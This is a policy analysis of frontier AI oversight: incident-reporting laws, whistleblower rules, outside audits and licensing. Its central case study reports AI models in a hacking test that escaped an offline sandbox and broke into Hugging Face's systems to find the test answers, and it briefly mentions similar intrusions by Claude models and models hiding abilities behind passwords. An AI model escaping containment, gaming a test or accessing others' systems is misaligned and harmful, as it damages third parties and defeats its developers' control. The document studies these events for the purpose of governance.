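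New York requires a report within 72 hours and California within 15 days, but California's period starts only when the developer discovers the incident. A company with poor monitoring may discover it late or hear about it from the victim. Short deadlines produce reports with little detail, because the company may still be trying to stop the damage. The Commission therefore asks for only a likely cause at first and leaves firm conclusions for a final report. For urgent cases, Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest a brief notice at once and a full account when the event is over. California allows but does not require developers to amend their reports when they learn more.

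### What happens to a report

An incident report in California must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. The Office of Emergency Services or the Attorney General may pass the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The public cannot obtain it through a records request.

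They will instead see an annual summary that combines the incidents and removes names. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Confidentiality makes sense for details that would help an attacker, but the law covers so few developers that a summary vague enough to hide which company had the incident may also be too vague for the others to learn from.

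LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the office also has no clear power to make a company change its conduct after a report. By contrast, the 2025 paper *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* proposes that developers notify a government agency of incidents and that the agency then help rewrite their safety and security procedures. The proposal is modelled on American rules for other security-critical sectors, and would also require developers to prepare a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model.

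A 2025 paper from CSET lists what a mandatory incident report should contain, including technical data, the severity of the harm, the people affected and the circumstances. It also recommends an independent agency to investigate whatever a company could not or did not include. Such an agency would be especially useful when the company has an interest in describing the event as minor.

### The Hugging Face incident

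In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model could hack. Researchers had switched off safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking and had confined the models to an environment with no internet access. The models reached the internet anyway and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena found no sign that anyone had told the models to do this.

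Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. According to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), OpenAI has said it learned of the problem only after Hugging Face's disclosure.

Anthropic had a similar problem to OpenAI's. It reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

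California's SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force at the time. Its clause on model weights doesn't fit, because the incident was not a theft of OpenAI's weights and nobody was injured. The clause on loss of control comes closer, since the models left the environment OpenAI had built to contain them, but it also requires death or bodily injury. The clause on catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, which describes some of what happened. But it concerns risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the harm to Hugging Face was far smaller.

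That leaves the clause on deception, which has several conditions. The models certainly got round OpenAI's controls, but it is much less clear that they did so by deceiving OpenAI, because they may just have used every means they could find to finish the task. OpenAI could also argue that the exception for tests applies, since it had removed safeguards to see how far the models' hacking would go. Arnold and Llerena think this argument is probably wrong, because the test was meant to measure hacking in a controlled setting, not to provoke an attack on a real company.

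Arnold and Llerena think the hardest condition to meet is that the event demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. An official could argue that the event met this condition because it showed that models could escape a test and attack a company on their own. A lawyer for the developer could reply that almost any improvement in capability adds some risk, and that a break-in with limited damage falls far short of mass casualties. Arnold and Llerena concluded, before California sued over the incident, that the law arguably did not require a report.

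Even if it had, OpenAI would have had to send the state a confidential statement of a few lines within 15 days. The public learned more, and sooner, from OpenAI's own announcement.

The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force. A similar incident next year would raise the same doubts in both states, because they share California's definition. New York's shorter deadline would not affect a company that decided it had nothing to report.

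Article 73 of the EU's AI Act does not apply, because the models were not part of a high-risk system such as a hiring tool. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 55 applies, for two reasons.

The dispute over harm is simpler. Nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed, so the only grounds for a report would be serious harm to property or a breach of rights, perhaps through exposure of personal data. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, is more helpful because it sets a specific deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches.

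The other dispute is whether the law covers a model still in testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that Article 55's duties begin when a company places a model on the market, and that OpenAI said an unreleased research model was mainly responsible. The AI Act also exempts research, testing and development before release, except for testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reported that it is unclear how this exception applies to a model that escapes from a closed test and affects real systems.

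Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the exemption probably puts the incident outside the reporting rules. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI did have to report it, but that the duty may not cover similar incidents in the future. Hardwareluxx reports that a Commission official believes the Act can apply when a model breaks out of a test and affects the EU market.

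The official's reading seems more sensible as policy. The reasons for exempting laboratory work no longer apply once a model is attacking another company's systems. But a developer shouldn't have to guess whether a regulator will read the exemption that way, and the Commission could settle the matter by publishing guidance.

Data protection law gives a clearer answer, but only for breaches of personal data. HSF Kramer explains that under British and EU rules such a breach depends on a failure of security, so it doesn't matter that the attacker was a machine. If the models reached personal data, though, the duty to report would fall on whoever was responsible for that data, more likely Hugging Face than OpenAI.

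### When did the Commission know?

OpenAI told the Commission, but accounts of when are hard to reconcile. On 23 July a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had sent a notification but did not say when, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. A week later, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them before the incidents became public, according to TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia*. But Hugging Face made its break-in public on 16 July, and OpenAI says it learned of the break-in only after that.

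These statements are consistent if the officials meant OpenAI's own announcement on 21 July. OpenAI would then have contacted them in the five days between. The exact day could matter, because the code of practice allows five days to report a cybersecurity breach.

*AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office opened an investigation into both companies in October. Hardwareluxx adds that the Commission had found the companies' voluntary accounts insufficient and wanted more information about their security, outside evaluations and monitoring. It had not found that either company broke the law.

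Two other incidents suggest how much the decision to report still depends on the developer. OpenAI filed an incident report after AI agents hijacked a German wiki, although The Next Web found no evidence of theft or measurable harm. A Commission spokesman told Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a developer has to report it.

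### Would stricter duties reduce voluntary disclosure?

OpenAI's announcement in July is the best available evidence for relying on voluntary disclosure. Laseter argues in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), an article from the University of Virginia's Darden business school, that policy should aim above all for fast disclosure and cooperation in fixing the problem. Badly designed rules could lead companies to disclose less, leaving both government and industry worse informed. Members of the U.S. House still introduced two bills within two days of OpenAI's announcement, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require some developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their systems.

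Laseter's worry is reasonable where a report exposes a company to punishment for the event, but much weaker where the law punishes only failure to report. Hugging Face had also already publicly disclosed the attack, so OpenAI's announcement is little evidence of what a developer would do if nobody else had noticed. Arnold and Llerena add that a voluntary system disadvantages candid companies, which attract more scrutiny than competitors that keep quiet. They also list basic facts that the public still lacked after the announcement, including how strong the test environment was and whether OpenAI had seen earlier warning signs.

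### Why insiders matter

A developer's most capable models are often available only inside the company, so outsiders cannot test them as they can a released product. Arnold and Llerena expect companies to run such models with fewer safeguards and increasingly use them for AI research, which may widen the gap between what the company and the government know.

As a partial remedy, California requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. The developer writes both the assessment and the summary. Arnold and Llerena warn that when a reporting duty depends on an assessment with no minimum standard, a company has a reason to do the assessment badly or not at all. If the summary is wrong, an employee who has seen the model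 in use is one of the few people who can tell officials.

### What California protects

California already had a general law protecting employees who report legal violations to a government agency or a superior. LawAI explains that SB 53 greatly expanded what this law covers by making it illegal for a developer to violate its own safety framework, mislead the public about catastrophic risk or fail to report a critical safety incident. Any employee who reasonably believes that the developer has done one of these things can now report it with protection from retaliation. A vague framework weakens this protection, because an employee who saw the company skip a test might find that the company had broken no specific commitment.

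SB 53 also protects some employees who report a danger, even if the company has broken no law. They must be responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to deal with the problem.

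Under the law, if employees show that their report contributed to a dismissal or other retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues and can make it pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins. LawAI considers the state fine for retaliation, at most $10,000, too small to deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue, so these private lawsuits matter more.

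When an employee complains through a large developer's anonymous internal channel, the company must also send them monthly updates on its response. (An internal audit unit could also receive staff concerns.) LawAI found that an employee needs only good faith to use the channel but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone who reported an honest but poorly supported suspicion could therefore lose the law's protection if the company found out who they were.

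### Criticism of the late amendments

The Assembly committee's analysis lists removing contractors from the whistleblower protections among the changes made to answer opponents. LawAI considers this a serious loss because frontier developers often hire contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour. Outside evaluation companies have no protection either. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports criticism that the late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, also criticises the law but credits it with creating a secure channel and requiring companies to tell staff about their rights.

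The threshold for danger is another problem. An employee who tells the Attorney General about a danger they expect to kill 49 people, but that involves no breach of the law, appears to have no protection, whereas existing New York law can protect a worker who warns of significant harm to one person. LawAI also points out that the definition excludes cyberattacks in which a person directs the model, however large the attack. It is also unclear which employees count as responsible for critical safety incidents. A broad reading could include everyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might cover only part of the safety team.

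The Hugging Face incident shows how these conditions could affect a real decision. Suppose Hugging Face had not noticed the break-in, and a safety researcher at OpenAI had discovered it and watched managers decide to say nothing. To report a violation of SB 53, the researcher would need a reasonable belief that the clause on deception applied, which specialist lawyers cannot agree on. Reporting a catastrophic danger instead would require reasonable grounds to connect the incident to a risk that meets the law's threshold for a catastrophe. The researcher would not have to be right in the end, but would have to make a difficult legal judgement before reporting, and may lose a career over the decision.

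A broader definition of a reportable incident would also help whistleblowers, because it would give employees a clearer violation to report. Legislatures could also protect employees who warn of serious harm without setting a minimum number of deaths, as New York's general whistleblower law does.

### The EU's anonymous channel

In November 2025, the European Commission opened an online channel for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act directly to the AI Office, which can demand documents from the developer. People can stay anonymous and still answer officials' follow-up questions. LawAI notes that the EU's general whistleblower directive is also broader than California's law in some respects, since it protects family members. In the San Francisco area, both partners in a couple often work in AI, and an employee may hesitate to speak if their partner could lose their job as a result.

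Anonymity is hard to keep in practice. If only six people worked on a test, managers will fairly quickly work out who wrote a detailed account of it. Someone working for an American developer in California may also struggle to rely on European protections against their employer. They can use the European channel to reach a regulator with real powers, but their protection from dismissal still depends mostly on California law.

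## Checking developers' claims through outside audits

In an external audit, an organisation independent of the developer examines records and systems that the public cannot see, and reports on whether the developer's claims about safety and security are true. Audits happen on a schedule, whereas incident reports and complaints reach officials only if somebody inside the company decides to send them. No American law yet requires frontier developers to undergo an audit. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and several pending bills would go further.

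### What an auditor looks at

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for such audits. Its 48 authors, who include Anderljung, Ball and Ramakrishnan, do not all endorse every claim. Some of the other authors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and could gain from a larger audit market.

An audit goes beyond a model evaluation, which measures what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Suppose a developer announces that it tested whether a new model would help with biological weapons, and released it only after its safeguards had passed. An evaluator could repeat the test, but an auditor would also check whether customers now use the model the company tested, whether managers followed the company's procedure when they approved the release, and whether staff were running another version with the safeguards switched off.

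Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's models and the software around them, its computing hardware, and its governance (who makes safety decisions and how). Hardware matters because any computing power the company can't account for may have gone into an undisclosed training run. Auditors would also check security, since thieves have already taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier developers. Unlike the California and New York laws, the plan also covers social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

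Nobody was doing all of this at the end of 2025. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and those with more access looked mainly at what models could do. The authors knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers can learn little from a clean audit report unless they know how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

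| Level | Length | Access | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; selected documents and interviews | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the inner workings of key systems; computing records, samples of logs and training data, records of decisions, interviews across the company | About $1 million or more |
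| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and internal messages about safety; authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections of sites and hardware | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors take most of what the company tells them on trust. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Such an audit rules out glaring problems in one system, but the auditors could still miss dangerous abilities that take skill to draw out. They would also probably not notice if staff ignored the company's written policies.

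AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun a sample of the company's tests, compare its release records with its stated policy, and interview staff about how the company actually makes decisions. They also check that the model they are examining is the one in public use. An outsider could then conclude, for example, that the company followed its release procedure for a particular model. Audits at this level can expose carelessness and selective reporting of test results. But the auditors assume that the parts they didn't sample resemble the parts they did, and that nobody is actively deceiving them, so they could miss a secret training run.

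At AAL-3, auditors can inspect the whole company and follow major training runs and releases as they happen. They could state that no undisclosed run had exceeded an agreed size, and most attempts at concealment would fail. But the company might have tampered with the monitoring equipment, so someone who expected it to exploit any chance to cheat would still hesitate to rely on this level when the stakes were very high.

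AAL-4 is for that sceptic, and borrows from arms control verification. Several teams work independently, inspectors arrive unannounced, and technicians destroy samples of hardware to look for tampering. Whistleblowers can earn rewards for reporting computing power the company has hidden. The authors think governments might need such audits to verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China. In January 2026 they judged AAL-4 infeasible and AAL-3 very difficult at best.

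They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and, soon, AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art. Price is a weak objection for those companies, since $1 million is 0.2% of $500 million, the yearly revenue at which the heavier state duties begin. A more serious problem is that both levels work best against carelessness and wishful thinking, and neither would reliably expose a company that set out to deceive its auditors.

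### Reviews of a developer's own promises

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), by Aidan Homewood and colleagues, covers a narrower check, in which an outsider assesses whether a developer follows its own safety framework, but not whether the framework is good enough. Homewood and colleagues distinguish these reviews from compliance audits, which typically test whether a company has met its legal obligations. In California the two overlap for large developers, because breaking their own framework also breaks the law.

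Anyone setting up a review has to decide who will carry it out, what evidence they will see and how much to publish. Evaluation groups know the models, while accounting firms know how to test a company's controls. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole result. The reviewer can learn what a company promised from published documents, but needs internal records and interviews to find out what it did. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and senior executives, and sometimes to regulators. The company could then publish a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair.

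A company with a vague framework could pass such a review every year. Brundage and colleagues observe that outsiders currently verify little, partly because developers' claims are too vague to verify. Reviewers could list the commitments they could not test, so that journalists and legislators can see which promises have little content.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The closest thing to a real audit of a frontier developer is a series of reviews by METR, a non-profit evaluation group, of Anthropic's reports on the risks from its own models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic had argued that these models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, which means acting on their own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts.

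Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. They point out that METR could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable because it had access to an unredacted document, which ordinary readers did not. By their definition of AAL-1, though, METR could not have ruled out deliberate concealment.

For a later model, Opus 4.6, METR (2026) used Anthropic's documents and its own measurements, including an estimate of the length of software tasks the model could complete and early results from several unreleased tests. Anthropic also supplied a non-public version of its sabotage report with additional passages.

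In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support that claim, which does not mean that the risk was high. METR also saw material that Anthropic kept confidential, so readers have to trust its judgement of evidence they cannot inspect, though an appendix explains how it conducted the review.

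In May, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with the changes METR's updated review had anticipated. METR promised to publish a further review if anything in the revised report materially affected its opinions.

The episode is good evidence that a reviewer with no legal powers can publish an unfavourable verdict and that a developer may respond. It is weaker evidence about what would happen at a company with something to hide. Anthropic shared its documents voluntarily, and METR needs developers' goodwill to get access to their next models. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators in this position may feel pressure to soften their conclusions.

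Auditors' workload is also growing. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report ran to 186 pages and covered three kinds of catastrophic risk, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on LessWrong. METR, which had between 21 and 50 staff when *Frontier AI Auditing* appeared, might struggle to check reports of that length from several developers at once.

### How audits fail

A developer that picks and pays its auditor can also replace it. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients. Outsiders may not notice that an audit has failed until something goes badly wrong. Warning signs would include an auditor that also sells consulting to the developer, or a developer that changes auditors after a critical draft report.

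One proposal for outside audits would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the developer, ban payments that depend on the audit's result, keep auditing separate from consulting, and require a waiting period before people move between auditor and developer. A company's internal audit unit could not substitute for an outside auditor. These rules are harder to apply in AI than in accounting. Financial rules often treat a client that provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees as a threat to the firm's independence, but an auditor that specialised in the few frontier developers could hardly stay below that limit. Many experts also hold private AI company shares that they can't sell quickly. Excluding all of these experts might leave too few qualified auditors, so the proposal would let them do supporting work if they disclosed their holdings.

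The money could instead come from insurers, an industry levy or a fund run by a regulator. The authors don't choose between these because there is little evidence on how well they work. A fund seems the most promising, since the regulator could both assign and pay auditors, who would then not risk losing their next contract by reporting problems. But it would probably need legislation, and officials who could tell a good auditor from a bad one.

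An accurate audit of one system can also mislead people about the company as a whole. Developers run many models at once, including internal ones with broader permissions than the public product, and they change settings after the auditors leave. A company may also secure its public service but leave its model weights poorly protected. People discover these gaps when something unaudited causes harm. For example, an audit limited to released products would have missed the unreleased model in the Hugging Face incident.

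Brundage and colleagues would therefore have audits cover the whole company and let auditors widen their inquiry as they learn more. The developer would have to pay for an audit of at least AAL-2 and give up much more of its staff's time.

Even an audit with a wide scope can fail if the company doesn't show the auditors enough. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports RAISE Act 2.0, told StateScoop that outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face incident had limited access to company information and only a few days. Readers of an audit can recognise this problem only if the auditor lists what the company refused to provide. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can.

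Developers have a legitimate worry about leaks, because every extra person with access to model weights is another possible route for theft. Auditors can work on the company's premises, or in secure computing environments that hide the model from them and their tests from the company. The second method is still immature. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried one version, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

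Auditors also need criteria to judge a company against, and in January 2026 no accepted set was detailed enough for frontier AI. Two auditors could therefore disagree about the same evidence, and a developer could choose the more lenient auditor. Rigid criteria can fail too, because companies can pass every item on a checklist while serious incidents continue.

Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after Enron to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The new body would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw the credentials of auditors who did poor work. Its inspections might include having a second team repeat some audits. Governments would have to pass laws to give it real authority, which may take time. Developers and auditors would also have reason to try to influence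 it. Until those laws pass, the main pressure for good audits would come from customers, insurers, investors and published comparisons of audits.

Lawmakers may also want to reward audits with protection from lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad liability shield in return for a shallow audit would make almost everyone worse off. Developers would probably buy the cheapest audit that qualifies. Brundage and colleagues think the case for a shield is strongest when a user deliberately misuses a model in a way the developer could not plausibly have prevented. A shield that narrow would give developers less reason to volunteer for an audit than a broad one would.

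Auditors may need protection from lawsuits. A small firm might refuse to examine the riskiest systems if a much richer company could sue it over a critical report. The proposal would protect auditors who acted in good faith and followed established practice.

### Making audits compulsory

Brundage and colleagues describe several ways to make audits more common. Governments could refuse to buy AI services, especially for health and defence, from developers that have not passed an audit at a specified level. Insurers could offer better terms for audited models, but governments would first have to settle whether ordinary policies may exclude harm from AI. Neither would much affect a company such as Safe Superintelligence, which isn't trying to sell a product. A legislature could cover such companies by requiring audits of every developer above a suitable threshold, with higher assurance levels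 for some. The EU's code of practice already asks its signatories for independent outside evaluations, provided they can find qualified assessors.

New York was the first of the three states to adopt an audit requirement. The original RAISE Act required large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance, but the 2026 amendments removed that requirement, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Senator Gounardes later introduced a separate bill on outside verification. The bill defines a verifier as someone the developer engages to check compliance with its safety framework, and excludes only the developer's affiliates (New York State Senate).

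The Illinois audit begins in 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The statute requires an audit of compliance with Section 10, which covers the safety framework, the reports that accompany new models and the company's public statements about risk. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit more broadly, as a check on compliance with the act's obligations. But the duty to report critical safety incidents is in Section 15. On a literal reading, the auditor would look at the company's procedures for handling incidents, which belong in the framework, but would not have to check whether the company had reported incidents to the state.

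The Illinois act gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can make auditors read documents on its premises and restrict their note-taking. It chooses and pays the auditor, but it may not hire one if either has a financial interest in the other, and it may not tie payment to the result. The act does not define a financial interest, and its audit provision has no waiting period for former employees and no limit on how much of an auditor's income can come from one developer.

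The auditor must say whether the company has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and recommend improvements. The lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. Even if officials ask to see the report, the company may redact trade secrets and security details, so the Attorney General could have to enforce the law without the report's most useful pages.

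Levi and colleagues note that a company faces a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to have the audit done, and up to $3 million for later violations. But the act sets no minimum assurance level, so a developer could probably satisfy it with a fairly light review. How rigorous the audits are will depend largely on how auditors interpret "generally accepted auditing standards" in a field that has few.

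Illinois legislators also disagree with researchers about whether there are enough auditors. The House sponsor, Representative Didech, said that small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms could do the work, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. Accounting firms can check whether managers signed the right forms, but they would need outside help to judge a test for biological weapons. The existing groups could probably manage basic yearly audits because there are so few large developers. Deeper audits would stretch them. The delay from 2027 to 2028, added by amendment, gives them a little more time to hire.

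| Law or proposal | How often | Who may audit | What the auditor judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, enacted | Yearly from 2028 | An independent third party with relevant expertise | Compliance with Section 10, and internal controls |
| RAISE Act 2.0, New York bill | Yearly | Examiners with a state licence | Safety practices and risk assessments |
| Great American AI Act, federal draft of June 2026 | Twice a year, and on request | Organisations with a federal licence | Compliance, and whether the company's safeguards are adequate |

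Licensing is the main improvement in the two proposals. PYMNTS, a business news site, reports that RAISE Act 2.0 would require yearly audits and make a senior officer certify the company's filings. The auditors would need a state licence, so New York could keep out unqualified firms, which Illinois has no direct way to do.

The federal draft goes further. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that large developers would have to hire "independent verification organizations" licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body. These organisations would assess whether a developer's framework and safeguards reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, so a company could not pass just by keeping weak promises. The FAQ from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), who co-wrote the draft, adds that the Commerce Secretary could set minimum quality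 standards. Without them, each verifier would have to decide for itself how much risk was acceptable.

Under the draft, the center's director would receive the audit reports and could order an extra audit at any time. That power would be valuable after an incident or a major release, because an audit of a fast-changing system can go out of date within weeks. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that the draft would also shield the verifiers from liability. Brundage and colleagues would accept such protection only for auditors who met professional standards, so whether the draft satisfied that condition would depend on how strictly the center licensed verifiers.

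The draft's sponsors followed it with the FRONTIER Act in July. It would set national standards for independent audits to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. Illinois will let developers follow designated federal rules instead of its own, but only if those rules require independent audits that are substantially equivalent to its own or stricter.

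## Requiring permission before training or release

Under a licensing system, a developer may not train or release a frontier model until a public body gives permission, which the body can refuse or later withdraw. An audit can show that a developer broke its promises, but by then people may already be using the model.

Licensing shifts much of the burden of proof from the government to the developer. To penalise a large developer under California's current law, the Attorney General must show that the company broke a rule, mostly from records that the company holds. Under licensing, the developer must show that it meets the conditions, and officials can refuse permission if its evidence is missing or unconvincing. They still need fines for companies that go ahead without permission, but it is far easier to prove that a company released a model without a licence than that it tested the model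 badly.

Licensing also shifts the burden of delay from the public to the company, which must wait while officials decide, even if its model turns out to be harmless. When officials can act only after a breach, the public bears the risk while they investigate.

### What a licence can cover

An agency can license the company or its individual models, and Anderljung and colleagues leave the choice open. A company licence, like a bank's, would depend on factors such as security, staff and risk management, and would cover every model the company trained. But withdrawing the licence would shut down the entire business, including services that hospitals and governments may rely on, so officials might hesitate. They could refuse a single model much more easily, but they would have to decide how much a developer can change an approved model before it needs approval again.

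Licences can also apply at different stages. A deployment licence lets a developer release a model widely, much as a company may sell a drug only after it passes the required tests. A development licence lets the developer train the model.

Anderljung and colleagues give several reasons for adding development licences besides the risk of theft before release. Companies use models internally and try them out on paid testers well before the public can use them. Some models may never be released because the company uses them to invent other products to sell. Officials who oversee training would also learn about new technology sooner and could update the rules faster.

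To get a development licence, a company might have to protect its models from theft, keep a register of risks and safety incidents, and assess the risks before each new training run. The United States already regulates some research this way. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone can test them, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government, undergo security checks and accept inspections.

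The Hugging Face incident supports the case for development licences. OpenAI had not released the more powerful of the two models that broke out of its test, so it would not yet have needed a deployment licence for that model. A development licence could have required OpenAI to isolate such tests properly, although an inspector might have missed the flaw that let the models out.

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024), by Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, adds a licence for the hardware stage. For example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. Alternatively, a single licence could cover the whole process, or an agency could license only the release but ask how the company had trained the model. Licensing only the release would mean less work for officials, but it would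 not address the theft of a model from a badly protected data centre during training.

Smith would require licensed developers to limit who can access a model, guard against disloyal staff, and test the model at intervals during training, before release and afterwards. After release, developers might also have to monitor what users ask and what the model answers. Smith expects many models to reveal new abilities and weaknesses even after careful testing, so an agency that stopped its oversight at release would miss many of them. An agency could also make an outside audit a condition of keeping the licence.

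### The approval process in *Certified Safe*

*Certified Safe* (2024) details how officials could approve frontier models. It adapts the process the US Federal Aviation Administration uses to certify new aircraft designs, and describes a hypothetical new agency, the Federal AI Administration, inside the Department of Energy. Any model that a developer plans to train with more than 10^26 operations would go through five stages, and the developer would need the agency's agreement to move from one stage to the next.

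The process would start during planning, when the developer would talk informally with officials about the design and then report how much computing power it intends to use. Most projects would fall below the threshold and leave the process at that point, though the agency could require a smaller model with an unusual design to continue.

Before training, the developer applies for authorisation. It describes the model, the training data and the intended uses, and gives a timetable for training. It also predicts the model's capabilities at several points during training, with a margin of error for each prediction. It sets out its safety measures and shows that the data centres are secure enough. A board of officials and independent experts reviews the application and can refuse it if the predictions are poorly supported. The developer has good reason to predict accurately, because it has to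 pay for unnecessary safeguards if it overestimates the model's capabilities and may have to stop training later if it underestimates them.

During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the unfinished model and tests it. If the results fall outside the predicted range, the developer must revise its forecast and perhaps improve its security. The board can also halt the run. The paper's example is a model that already matches the best in the world a third of the way through training and is still improving quickly.

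Meanwhile, the agency writes a list of requirements that the finished model must meet, and the developer plans tests to show that it meets each one. Aviation requirements can be very specific. For example, an aircraft's emergency lights must stay bright enough for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. New designs bring extra requirements, such as the 32 for the Airbus A380. Similarly, if tests during training suggested that a model would be able to use the internet by itself, the agency might require it to obey the instructions that websites post for automated visitors.

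After training, the developer runs the planned tests and argues from the results that the model meets every requirement. Officials have full access to the model. They inspect the sites involved and repeat a sample of the tests without telling the developer in advance which ones. They can also run their own tests, which no developer has seen. If they aren't satisfied, they can ask for more evidence. The developer can also change the model, which means repeating many of the tests, or ask for approval for more limited uses. When officials approve a model, they issue a document listing the permitted uses, and any other use is illegal.

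Approval doesn't expire on a fixed date. The agency and the developer keep testing the model after release, using the latest techniques for drawing out its abilities. The developer must report incidents, tell officials when it plans to retrain the model to fix a problem, and accept inspections. If the developer breaks the conditions, the agency can fine it or suspend or revoke the approval.

*Certified Safe* discusses how a company might cheat. It grades each difficulty as shallow (solvable), deep (needing much more work) or blurry (too uncertain to judge). It considers secret training a shallow problem, since few data centres are large enough and officials could find them, partly through a 2023 executive order that required their owners to report them to the government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the problem is probably harder now.

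The paper rates secret use of a finished model as a deep problem. A company could get one model approved and then run a different one, or copy a new model for its own engineers before approval. Volkswagen did something similar when it fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that cut emissions only during laboratory tests. It gave regulators false explanations until an employee defied instructions and told them the truth. An AI developer might train a model to hide its abilities from anyone without a password. *Certified Safe* suggests technical checks to confirm that the model in use is the approved one, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. Licensing therefore still depends on many of the same sources of information as lighter rules.

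### Chips that stop without a licence

Hardware could also prevent a developer from training a large model without permission. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors what goes in and out. This processor would check for a valid licence, a digital code that only the licensing authority could issue, before letting the chip take part in a very large training run. The authority might grant a licence to a developer that had passed an audit.

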